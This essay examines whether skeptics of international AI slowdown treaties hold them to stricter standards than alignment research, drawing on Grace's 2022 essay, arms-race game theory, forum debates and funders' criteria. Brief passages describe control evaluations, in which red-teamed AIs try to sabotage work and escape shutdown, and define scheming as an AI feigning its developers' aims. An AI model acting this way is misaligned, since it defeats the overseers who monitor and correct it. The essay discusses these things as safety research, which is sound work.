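# Isolated Demands for Rigor in Skepticism About International AI Governance

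## What an isolated demand for rigor is

An isolated demand for rigor is a strict standard that a critic applies to one claim but not to comparable claims the critic accepts. The standard itself may be reasonable. For example, someone might want a randomised trial before believing that a vitamin prevents colds. That demand is isolated if the same person takes a rival vitamin because a cousin recommended it. Scott Alexander set out the idea in 2014 in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, on his blog Slate Star Codex.

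People have since made this charge in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some people who worry about AI doubt that governments could ever agree to slow it down, and ask anyone who proposes this for a plan with a proven path to success. Some of them also seem to back technical research on making AI safe, which has no proven path either. The researcher Katja Grace and others have called this a double standard.

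### The rustler, the air strikes and the Science Czar

Alexander's opening example comes from the philosopher John Perry. Heraclitus held that nobody can step into the same river twice, because the river has changed by the second step. Perry imagined another Greek claiming Heraclitus's ox on the grounds that it was no longer the animal Heraclitus had bought, and guessed that Heraclitus would quickly find some everyday notion of identity that applied to oxen. Alexander makes Heraclitus a cattle rustler in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, he argues that identity does not exist, so the cow belongs to nobody. But he also deposits the proceeds in a bank and expects the banker to recognize him the next week as the same person.

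Alexander has no objection to the philosophy, which he thinks Heraclitus could hold honestly in two ways. He could be a "holy madman" who gives up property altogether, or a "worldly scholar" who lives by the ordinary notion of identity while remembering its limits. Applied fairly, the argument would stop both Heraclitus and the rancher from owning anything. Heraclitus applies it only to other people's cows, and Alexander uses "stealing cows" as shorthand for this offence through the rest of the essay.

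The air strikes example comes from a real dispute in August 2013, when the United States was deciding whether to intervene in Syria. The journalist Matt Yglesias wrote in Slate that military strikes were an extremely expensive way to help foreigners, and that the same money would save more lives if it went to the top-rated charity of GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness. Alexander's reply on Slate Star Codex, *Military Strikes Are An Extremely Cheap Way To Help Foreigners* (2013), makes two distinct objections.

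One is about the numbers. Alexander put the cost of the American intervention in Libya at about $1 billion and its benefit at roughly 15.5 million quality-adjusted life years (years of life, marked down for how bad they are to live through). That is about $65 per quality-adjusted year, against about $75 for malaria nets. But nearly all of the benefit rests on a guess that six million Libyans would have lives 0.1 better, on a scale that runs to 1, for 25 years after Gaddafi fell. Without that guess, counting only the 25,000 casualties he supposed the intervention had prevented, the cost is nearer $2,300 per year, about thirty times that of the nets. Commenters on the post criticized the guess at once.

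The other objection is to the standard itself, and it holds however bad the Libyan numbers are. Every policy is less cost-effective than the best charity, including public television and the subsidised preschools that Yglesias had praised. If he would not defund those to buy malaria nets, the comparison gives him no special reason to oppose air strikes, because no government programme could pass it. Alexander proposed the fairer test of whether a programme does more good than tax cuts or typical government spending, since that is where the money would really go.

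Yglesias has a defence. He conceded in the article that a policy can be worth doing without being the best one available. His closing complaint was about people who will consider spending billions on foreigners only when the money buys explosives, which is close to a charge of inconsistency against the hawks. So it matters whether a critic rejected something *because* it failed the standard or only mentioned that it did.

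Alexander imagines a Science Czar who decides which findings count. A team that favours the minimum wage publishes a study showing that it helps the economy, with p < 0.05. (Roughly, a result that strong would turn up less than one time in twenty if the minimum wage did nothing.) The Czar calls this standard shoddy and asks for p < 0.01, which the team reaches five years later. The Czar then objects that the study is only correlational and wants a randomised trial, so every country in the world splits itself in half for ten years to run one, and the minimum wage comes out ahead again. Now the Czar worries about publication bias, the chance that other teams ran the same experiment and didn't publish their dull results.

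Up to this point Alexander sides with the Czar, because a careful scientist might make any of these demands. Then somebody reports that six restaurants in a small Ohio town showed a nonsignificant trend in the other direction, and the Czar announces that the minimum wage is bad and moves on to the next topic.

### Testing a charge

The Czar's treatment of the Ohio study shows that he applies his standards selectively, which his demands alone would not show. Alexander therefore suggests running the same argument on a control case, as an experimenter compares treated patients with untreated ones. He gives the example of the McGrews' probability argument for the truth of the Gospels. A reader who cannot follow the mathematics can still ask whether it would work equally well for Mormonism, which Alexander calls "the control group for Christianity". The check is appealing mostly because it requires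 no expertise in the standard itself.

Some critics apply their standards consistently. The statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts the statistics behind IQ, and Alexander doesn't object, because Shalizi is just as strict about everybody's statistics. Alexander objects to people who readily talk about crime rates and blood pressure but become strict only when IQ comes up.

A critic makes an isolated demand for rigor if they reject a proposal for failing a standard, their favoured alternative fails it too, and no relevant difference between the two justifies holding the rejected proposal to a stricter standard.

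The Czar rejected the findings in favour of the minimum wage because of weak significance, no randomisation and possible publication bias. Those objections alone would only make him strict, but he accepted the Ohio study, which does worse on every count. Its trend is not significant even at the level he called shoddy, it seems not to have been randomised, and any number of other people could have looked at six restaurants, found nothing and not published.

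The Czar might offer two excuses, but neither clears him of the charge. The first is that a minimum wage is an intervention, so its supporters carry the burden of proof, while leaving wages alone needs no study. People argue this way about AI too. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the burden on those who want a moratorium, on the grounds that governments do not pause most new technologies. The argument has some force, but it would only entitle the Czar to say "not proven, so leave wages alone". He said instead that the minimum wage is bad, and that claim needs evidence as much as the opposite claim does. The second excuse is that economic theory had already made harm very likely, so a small study was enough to convince him. Even if his belief was strong enough for six restaurants to settle the matter, a randomised trial on every country on Earth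 should still have moved him a little.

In real cases, two proposals always differ in some way, and the argument is mostly about whether the difference matters. A critic of an AI treaty, for example, can say that treaties coerce people and that a bad one could do lasting harm, whereas a failed research project mostly wastes money.

### What a successful charge proves

A successful charge proves that the critic is inconsistent. It leaves open whether the rejected proposal is any good. There is a nice illustration in *Divergence causes isolated demands for rigor*, an essay about why groups are so hard on outsiders. The Bates method is a set of eye exercises that supposedly improves eyesight. Its critics object that followers might forget to wear their glasses while driving, or might neglect proper eye care. Those are isolated demands: anyone who owns glasses might forget them, and glasses can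 put a person off getting laser surgery. But the critics also point out that there is no good evidence that training changes how the eye bends light, and this objection is fair and sufficient. The method does not become any better because most of the complaints about it are unfair. (The essay adds that the unfair complaints do damage of their own, since a reader who spots them may stop trusting the fair one.)

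A critic who rejects a treaty because it has no proven path to success, but supports alignment research that has none either, can become consistent by rejecting both or by giving both a chance. Treaty advocates who point out the inconsistency naturally hope for the second, but the inconsistency alone is no reason to prefer it. The choice should depend on whether the standard was reasonable. If no plan for dealing with very powerful AI could meet it, applying it evenly would leave the critic with no plan, which is a good reason to relax it. If some plans could meet it, the critic may do better to keep the standard and stop supporting alignment research.

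### Who is being inconsistent

Suppose a forum has a hundred regulars. Forty think both treaties and alignment research are hopeless, another forty do alignment research and would welcome a treaty, and the rest post about other things. A visitor will find harsh demands for proof in the threads about treaties and warm encouragement for unproven ideas in the threads about research, and will conclude that the forum has a double standard, even though no individual member has one.

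Something like this could well be true of AI safety, but the charge does not apply to Geoffrey Irving. He is clearly an alignment researcher. He was a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and his new nonprofit, Resolution, is pursuing what Reed (2026), who interviewed him, described as a portfolio of neglected research bets. He also defends pauses. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argued that a leading company could usefully stop its capability research on its own, and start again if nobody followed.

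An accuser has to show that a named person or institution holds the double standard, with both the strict demand and the lenient one on record. Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) describes a "sophisticated and worldly position" that worries about over-regulating AI. She may be right about the mood, but a general mood has no specific favoured alternative, so there is no second standard to compare. Joe Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic, but he says at the top of *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that he speaks only for himself, so his words aren't evidence that Anthropic has a double standard. Dates matter too, because someone who made a sceptical remark about pauses in 2021 and gave a grant to alignment researchers in 2026 may have come to support pauses in between.

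### Alignment agendas and governance proposals

Carlsmith distinguishes *safety progress*, which is getting better at building more capable AI safely, from *capability restraint*, which is being able to hold back AI development when safety requires it. Alignment research belongs mainly to safety progress, and treaties mainly to capability restraint.

An alignment agenda is a research programme meant to make advanced AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Alignment is a research problem because engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. As Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, automated training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers inside the system, and nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give it a chosen goal.

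In this debate, a governance proposal is a plan for states to agree to slow, limit or halt the development of the most capable AI. Most of these plans respond to worries about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The proposals come in two main kinds.

A shutdown is an internationally agreed halt to work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement for one. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that many operations in training. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would be a postponement, lasting until developers could proceed safely.

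Under a controlled slowdown, development continues at a slower, monitored pace. The best-known example is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the plan, the United States and China find nearly all the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. They then raise the permitted level of capability together, stopping in the mid-2030s when AIs are about as able as the top human geniuses. For roughly the next ten years they keep those AIs under guard and have them work on alignment and other problems. In the scenario this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group also takes a shutdown seriously. In the discussion of its *AI 2040*, one of the people behind it wrote that a shutdown "might even be better than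 Plan A".

Alignment and governance draw on the same small pool of people and money, even though both kinds of agreement exist largely to give alignment research more time. A funder who pays for technology to monitor data centres, as Alexander has recommended, has less left for alignment teams. Alexander (2026) explains in *Against SURA* how their needs differ. A global pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and the means to check compliance. If the race goes on regardless, the best hope may be a safety-minded company with a strong alignment team and a lead over its rivals, which would use that lead for research at the last moment. By his account, the AI safety community bet on the company route until about 2023, then moved effort towards a pause as public concern grew.

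The conflict is strongest over people. The position Alexander was attacking holds that safety-minded employees should quit the leading companies, but an alignment researcher who quits can't help from inside if the race continues. Political attention is also scarce, though it has grown. By September 2026, CNA was explaining to a general audience why slowing down might be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War (*Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). A minister with time for one AI measure can press companies to do more safety research or open talks with Beijing, but not both. Irving's version of a pause would ease some of this conflict, since the company that stopped its capability work would move those staff onto alignment and products.

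## How the charge was first made against AI safety researchers

### The case against slowing down in 2022

In 2022, the AI safety community was still placing its hopes in friendly AI companies. Scott Alexander said the most common question he got when he wrote about AI safety was why the community didn't oppose all AI companies. He answered it in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, an Astral Codex Ten post that some readers later cited as the case against slowing down.

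He began by imagining that Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He thought the AI field was like that. People who worried about AI destroying the world had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and DeepMind and OpenAI employed two of the biggest safety teams. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would therefore hurt the wrong ones, because it would work best on companies that could be shamed. If they slowed down, companies like Facebook that cared less about safety would take the lead.

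Regulation could bind every American company at once, and Alexander imagined several versions, including one in which the biggest companies helped write rules that kept everyone else out. But American rules don't apply in China, so he asked whether readers would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that a thirty-year delay might let alignment research become so good that even sceptics paid attention.

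He also worried about losing allies. The companies funded their safety teams well and gave them the latest models to study, and future safety researchers would mostly have to come from ordinary AI researchers, who generally like AI research. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) quotes a blunter version of this worry from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher. Byrnes predicted that regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought that merely trying to regulate would make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

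Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected that restraint would not last. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it too. He argued that if the leaders all held back, they would only postpone the deadline for solving alignment, unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere on Earth.

Doubts about coordination were not new. In an older forum exchange, one participant found it fairly plausible that a leading company would build a sufficiently aligned AI and save the world. A world government that kept such AI from ever being built, set up by leaders like Trump, Putin and Xi, seemed much crazier. The same person guessed that technical work could cut the risk of catastrophe by 5% far more easily than coordination could, and yet agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody knew how to make a nice AI. In another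 thread, a commenter wrote that coordination would most likely fail, but that technical solutions deserved urgent work because their difficulty was so uncertain. Of course, the difficulty of coordination was uncertain as well. (The commenter did want people to push on both.)

Alexander's post already contains a short version of the double-standard charge. He wrote that a deal with China was "not technically prevented by the laws of physics" but sounded really hard. When he said this to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than the technical alignment problem. "Okay, fine, you win this one," he answered. The concession matters because he had called China the biggest problem for regulation. If a deal with China is no harder than alignment, its difficulty alone can't be a reason to prefer alignment research.

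In September 2022 he described *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an overview of different opinions, and in March 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, he asked readers not to cite it as an argument against slowing AI. He said he was "not against" slowing AI, and had written the piece because every few weeks somebody published an essay calling for a slowdown with no specifics, everyone agreed, and nothing got done.

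### Different standards of ambition

Katja Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022 at AI Impacts, a research group she runs that studies the future of AI. Near the start she condenses years of conversations into an imaginary one. Some people fear that AI might kill everyone, so they propose to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness" to prevent it. Others say this sounds extremely ambitious. The first group agree, but they think it is important and that they are extremely smart. After fifteen years of work they give up. When the others suggest trying to stop people from building the dangerous AI, the first group reply that this would mean coordinating many people, and that they aren't delusional.

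Grace thought this was a mistake. Perhaps her strongest view, she said, was that one shouldn't apply "such different standards of ambition" to the two kinds of work. By ambition she meant roughly how hard a task can look before people won't try it. Alignment researchers responded to huge obstacles with huge effort, but she found that people dropped the idea of slowing AI down when they saw smaller ones. She doubted that slowing AI was much harder than designing safe versions of machines that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone else designed dangerous ones.

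She also tested the argument on a control case, much as Alexander recommends. If people had taken the same attitude to technical safety, she wrote, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up, and there would be no AI safety community.

She tentatively favoured some efforts to slow AI but could have gone either way. She mainly wanted people to think before dismissing the whole idea.

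Grace also suspected in her essay that people in the field treat any force above zero as if it were infinite. On this reasoning, a delay that can't last forever counts as no delay, a regulation that won't stop every dangerous project is worthless, and any economic incentive to build AI will overwhelm any incentive not to. Yudkowsky's remark about the deadline could encourage this habit, although he only said that the deadline would move. Grace thought even a year or two of delay could matter a lot, because safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and the public might change its mind as fast as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020.

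An alignment researcher would presumably be pleased with a method that caught half of a model's lies, so a rule that stopped half of all dangerous projects ought to please them too. They could answer that one surviving project might kill everyone, but one undetected lie might also do so. Still, Grace names nobody who applies this double standard, calls her diagnosis "very possibly" unfair, and gives the subject only a paragraph.

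### Technologies that people have held back

She thought some of the resistance came from an assumption that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard of. She answered with a list of technologies that she guessed were valuable and that people had developed much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, recreational drugs and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, biologists declared a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), then wrote guidelines that prohibited some others.

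Genetically modifying human embryos is probably her best example. It might make a country more competitive, yet as far as she knew hardly any country pursued it, even though no explicit agreement prevented it. When a scientist in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, the authorities imprisoned him. Nuclear power also shows that caution can spread without a treaty. According to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, American regulations seem to have slowed nuclear power research around the world, and countries building new plants still use designs from before 1970.

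The list is good evidence against the claim that nobody ever holds back a valuable technology, but it is weaker evidence about AI. One commenter pointed out that governments had restricted nuclear power more than nuclear weapons, and that if they treated AI the same way, people could lose the medical benefits and be left with the military systems. Several of the restrictions on the list also look like mistakes. Someone who has read about the strep A ban might reasonably want fewer regulations of that kind.

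Grace also argued that people picture coordination too grandly, as a treaty that binds every country against its own interests. Almost nobody eats sand, and no treaty is needed to prevent it, because almost nobody wants to. If advanced AI would kill the people who built it, building it is like eating sand, and spreading good information might achieve much of the coordination needed.

Another commenter gave what seems to me a serious objection to this, and it doesn't depend on anyone being selfish.

 

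Developers choose whether to make the current best system 1% better, rather than choosing between safe AI and deadly AI. Each step usually goes well, and nobody knows which one will be fatal. If 99 companies think the next step is too dangerous and one disagrees, that one can take it.

### The three games

People who think a slowdown is hopeless often say that AI is an arms race, and Grace used simple game theory to examine whether it is. In the game, two players each own ten units of resources and must decide whether to build, which uses up one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes everything the other owns. If both build, neither gains anything and each has wasted a unit.

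In this arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. A player who builds gets 9 instead of 0 if the other passes, and loses 1 instead of 10 if the other builds. So both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

Grace then added the possibility that what the players are building destroys the world. In what she called the suicide race, the world is destroyed if either player builds, so neither should build, whatever the other does. In her third game, the safety-or-suicide race, building destroys the world only some of the time. She worked through the case where the chance is 50%, but the general case takes only a few more lines to work out.

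If destruction has probability *p* and costs each player their ten units, a player who builds alone pays 1, gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 10 with probability *p*, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*. If both build, each pays 1 and loses 10 with probability *p*, for an expected payoff of −1 − 10*p*. A player who passes while the other builds loses 10 either to the rival or to the catastrophe.

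| Your choice | The other player passes | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

If the other player passes, building is better only when 9 − 20*p* is above zero, so when *p* is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is better only when −1 − 10*p* is above −10, so when *p* is below 0.9. A player should therefore always build when *p* is below 0.45, never build when it is above 0.9, and do whatever the other player does in between. Grace's 50% falls in this middle range, where a player who builds alone loses 1 on average, players who both build lose 6 each, and players who both pass lose nothing.

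So the existence of a rival doesn't by itself make a race inevitable. Someone who says it does also has to argue that the chance of destruction is low, or that the rival will build anyway.

Someone who believes in the race can easily add these things, though. On Grace's numbers, building beats passing whenever the probability that the rival will build is above 2 − 0.9/*p*. A player who thinks AI has an even chance of destroying the world should therefore build if they think the rival is more than 20% likely to. If the rival believes that *p* is 5%, the rival will certainly build, so the more worried player should build too, unless they put the danger above 90%.

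Grace's own evidence about the danger also puts many people on the side of building. In a survey she cites, the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction, far below 45%.

But she acknowledged that the numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on one of them, which makes extinction exactly as bad as losing to the rival. If extinction is scored as −100 instead of −10, a sole builder expects 9 − 110*p*, and building alone is no longer worthwhile once *p* passes about 8%, which is inside the range that the median researcher gave. At *p* = 50%, a player should now build only if they are more than 92% sure that the rival will. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because a rival who builds has already put the world at risk, and building as well only protects a player from losing to the rival. Much of the argument about racing therefore depends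 on how much worse extinction is than defeat, and how sure anyone can be about what the rival will do.

Grace also made a spreadsheet for a more complicated race, in which each player divides their effort between safety and speed. In her example, a player should put everything into safety, even though this leaves them no chance of finishing first. She chose conditions that seem to clearly favor racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into speed, and the opponent might do worse things with a victory. Safety is still the better choice in her model because half of the player's safety work also benefits the opponent, and a fairly safe victory by the opponent is better than an unsafe one by the player. The result depends heavily on this shared benefit, since a player whose opponent ignored the research would be giving up the race for nothing. Grace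 thought her models were probably not very good, and claimed only that they were better than the intuitions behind arms races.

### Whether the pattern existed

When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, commenters soon began debating whether people in AI safety really dismissed coordination. Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI for academia around 2017, said he had been part of many conversations like Grace's imaginary one. He estimated that one or two dozen people at the core of the LessWrong community had called people in AI governance "delusional" or treated them that way. He described this group as an influential minority.

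Critch's written example was a reply by John Wentworth to one of Critch's posts. In the post, Critch had suggested that a company could show alarming AI capabilities to influential outsiders, who might then help with regulation. Wentworth asked why governments would jointly prevent scary AI when they don't even ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Readers gave the reply 139 points. Critch took this as a sign that placing hope in outsiders was a bit of a taboo.

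Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, disagreed. He said that people suggested coordination all the time, that Critch's post had earned about 100 points, and that Wentworth had asked the obvious question. Habryka seems right about this example. Wentworth asked how the plan would work, which is much less than asking for proof that it would. His question would be an isolated demand only if he accepted alignment proposals without asking the same question, and the exchange contains no evidence that he did. Another commenter, who then worked at OpenAI, called Critch's accusation "hyperbolic and unfair" because the entire field of AI governance was founded on coordinating with outsiders. Critch replied that he hadn't meant people like that commenter.

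Something similar had happened earlier in 2022. Grace mentions a "quasi-taboo" on slowing AI and credits the observation to a LessWrong writer called lc, who had proposed persuading AI researchers to quit. But lc withdrew the word "taboo" after a commenter replied that he had been discussing the idea with people on and off for five years. The commenter had considered a slowdown but long argued against it, because he thought industry insiders were the only recognised experts on AI and it would be foolish to antagonise them. He changed his mind partly because he now expected very powerful AI around 2030 instead of 2040. Another commenter, however, said that the subject did feel taboo, and compared it to asking a stranger an inane question.

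Grace's evidence was her own conversations, which she described as a "one-person window" onto a big community that might look different in Washington or elsewhere in Berkeley. Critch's experience makes it quite likely that the attitude was common in some influential circles. But he and Habryka knew many of the same people and still disagreed about how common it was, and neither had counted. Grace's imaginary dialogue also has the same speakers express both enthusiasm for alignment and contempt for coordination, but an accuser would need to show that real people held both attitudes.

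The sceptics she names don't establish the charge either. Alexander wasn't against slowing down. Byrnes thought regulation would backfire as well as fail, so difficulty was not his only objection. Yudkowsky comes closest to fitting the charge. He worked on alignment for years without a proven path to success, then dismissed restraint because it would only buy time, but by 2022 he had lost hope in alignment too.

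Byrnes himself later pressed the point, when another writer complained that much of the AI safety community acted as if solving technical alignment would be enough. He asked whom specifically the writer imagined they were arguing against. He pointed out that MIRI had left technical research for governance, and guessed that the career adviser 80,000 Hours steered about as many people towards governance and outreach as towards alignment. The writer answered that they meant most people working on topics such as interpretability and deception in AI. Byrnes objected that this was circular, since defining the community as people who do alignment research guarantees that its members do alignment research. A technical safety researcher then said that they did technical work because they were best at it and gave almost all their donations to governance.

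## What alignment research has to show before it is funded

Funders' decisions are better evidence than forum comments of how leniently people judge alignment research. Commenters can encourage every project, but a funder who accepts one proposal has less money for the rest. Several funders also publish what they look for.

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest that relies partly on guesses from public information. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, came next with about $60 million.

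### Asking for a good experiment

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest. The funder welcomed people who had "barely thought about" the research topics and said they could apply without being sure they would accept a grant. Small grants would probably require only a fuller plan, a budget and a short video call after that. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million.

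Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in technical AI safety (TAIS), with criteria for each in a separate guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025). One of its favourite areas was control evaluations, which test whether people could safely use an AI that was secretly trying to sabotage them. A blue team builds a system in which AIs do useful work under supervision. A red team then decides how the AIs will behave and tries to cause a specific harm before the blue team can shut the AIs down. Applicants had to propose a set of safeguards, a strong red team, and tasks that resembled valuable real work.

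These demands concern the quality of the experiment. Nobody had to show that control would work on a superintelligence, and the funder warned that it might not, because a clever enough AI could tell a test from a real opportunity.

The criteria in other areas were similar. Researchers looking for inputs that make a model misbehave had to find cases where it pursued a forbidden goal competently, because the funder expected clumsy failures to disappear as models improved. Theorists had to check their claims against real neural networks. The funder explained its concerns about advanced AI and warned that it might ask applicants to connect their work to them, but it didn't expect each project to show how it would lead to safe AI.

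It wanted techniques that would still work on AI far more capable than people, but was "far from confident that any existing techniques have this property", because most rely on the AI being unable to outsmart us completely. It also said that the research in its 21 areas might not advance far enough to help with the first really dangerous AIs, or might rest on confused assumptions.

The funder was just as blunt about past results. One idea for making AI safer is to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects such as virology. The funder said existing methods "utterly fail" to do this and asked for better ones. It also asked for alternatives to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to, because this had not produced AI agents that reliably avoid bad goals. I think asking for better methods is a sensible response to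 failure. Someone who treats a few broken treaties as proof that treaties fail is drawing a much stronger conclusion from a similar kind of evidence.

### The higher bar for moonshots

Open Philanthropy was stricter about three areas of alignment research. It set a high bar for them and advised people with other options to avoid these areas. One was "new moonshots", meaning entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

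Moonshot applicants needed a strong record of progress in a difficult field. They also needed a strong case that the central problems of their agenda were tractable, with some opportunity to test their ideas against reality. Finally, they had to explain how the work would deal with scheming "if all the research bets pay off". Scheming is when an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own.

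That condition about the bets is generous, since an applicant has to describe what success would achieve but can leave open how likely it is. A treaty advocate held to the same standard would have to explain how an agreement would reduce the danger if states signed and followed it, but could say much less about whether they would.

The demand for tractability is harder to meet, and it is much like what sceptics ask about treaties. A global halt to work on superintelligence is ambitious and untested, so it is more like a moonshot than a control evaluation. A critic who is equally wary of moonshots and treaties is consistent, and the funder's written criteria show that some people who fund alignment research have this kind of wariness.

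The funder had doubts about moonshots because they had not made clear progress, and because its staff might not be able to tell a useful proposal from a misguided one. But it was willing to fund detailed planning before it was convinced by an idea. It offered planning grants of three or six months so that people could write out their ideas in more depth, consult advisers and look for partners.

### Other funders of alignment research

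The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched The Alignment Project in July 2025, with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. Its assessors ask whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver it. A proposal is feasible if the researchers have clear objectives and methods and can realistically finish within their time and budget. In arguments about treaties, feasibility usually means that the whole goal would have a reasonable chance of success if people seriously tried. The assessors don't ask alignment researchers to show this, which would be much harder.

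Alignment funders are still selective. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 teams applied, 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants. Staff helped the shortlisted teams sharpen their theory of change, an account of how the work would lead to the result they want. An applicant could therefore get through the first round with a rough one.

One of the winning teams, at Stanford, is studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's numbers during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible models will result. The team hopes that a more predictable optimiser will let developers steer training towards safer outcomes. This could be a very good project, but many uncertain steps remain between it and a safe superintelligence.

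The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) is more explicit about its leniency. Its grantmakers write in *Our grantmaking process* that they are most excited by a clear theory of change, but will also fund work with a vaguer case if they think it is sufficiently positive.

Some of these bets have done well. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the organisation's early AI grants as highly speculative. In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to a summer programme for future safety researchers, which some people connected with a Stanford student initiative were running as a side project. A funder that demanded proof would have turned it down. The first group had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, runs several groups of around 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

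The letter includes a similar story about advocacy. In the 2010s, the same funder made small grants to groups campaigning for more housing in American cities, when the cause had almost no organisers. Those grants didn't look especially promising either, but the groups went on to lead successful campaigns for new housing laws in New York and California. The two stories show that the funder has been willing to back untested campaigners as well as untested researchers. They don't show how often such grants fail, because a funder naturally picks successes for its annual letter.

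Coefficient Giving now decides much faster. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking says that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the organisation approved $10 million for him to start an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit. Twelve days is enough time to judge a person and an idea, but not to check a path to safe superintelligence, even if one existed.

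### What the same funders ask of governance work

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance invited work on six subjects, including international governance. The funder wanted people to develop and vet ways for many countries to govern AI together, and to improve cooperation between the most important states. Applicants were meant to spend no more than an hour on the first form.

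The funder judged applicants mainly on their theory of change, track record and strategic judgement, and later looked at risks, costs and scale. The theory of change only had to be plausible. The funder didn't ask anyone to prove that governments would agree to a proposal, and it was willing to pay for research arguing that a current proposal was unfeasible or unwise.

The largest funder's written standards don't support a simple charge of double standards. Alignment research may have no proven path to success, but the funder doesn't require one of governance research either. The standards differ in two smaller ways. All governance applicants needed a theory of change, whereas most technical applicants only had to be ready to discuss the funder's worries if it asked. Governance applicants also had to identify how their project might fail or do harm.

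Open Philanthropy had no general requirement of that kind for technical research, although the Alignment Project asks applicants to consider potential risks. Technical research can have side effects. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to get better ratings. The method came out of safety research, and it helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

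Other funders support governance more directly. According to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, one of its funds supported discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control in 2025, which is close to what treaty advocates want. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million that year, about $29 million of it to AI causes. The fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose priorities include speed limits for AI, off-switches and committees that could veto risky projects.

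Funders may still be stricter in practice than their written standards suggest. The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws and held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years before it closed for lack of money. A former employee complained that funders held advocacy to an unreasonably high standard. By the employee's account, though, the funders worried less about whether Congress would pass a law than about the harm a clumsy group might do. It could make AI a partisan issue, help pass a bad law that would be hard to repeal, or use up politicians' limited patience with the subject.

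The former employee also admitted that the group had hired too quickly and that two members of the founding team had left early. Several people familiar with the funders blamed the closure mostly on problems like these. Judging one organisation's management strictly is different from demanding proof that advocacy will work.

### Money and staff

A LessWrong commenter defending the idea of a treaty claimed that technical safety research had received 10 to 50 times as much funding as policy and advocacy, and suggested that governance solutions might look unworkable because people hadn't tried hard enough.

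The claim is probably too strong for policy work as a whole. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) reports that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 489 worked at 45 organisations concerned with policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. Its estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the non-technical share of the field grew from a quarter to nearly half.

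If technical work received ten times as much money, it had about eight times as much per person, and if it received fifty times as much, about forty times. Technical researchers do cost more, because they need computing power and could earn very high salaries at AI companies, but eight times as much per person still seems a lot, and forty times seems implausible.

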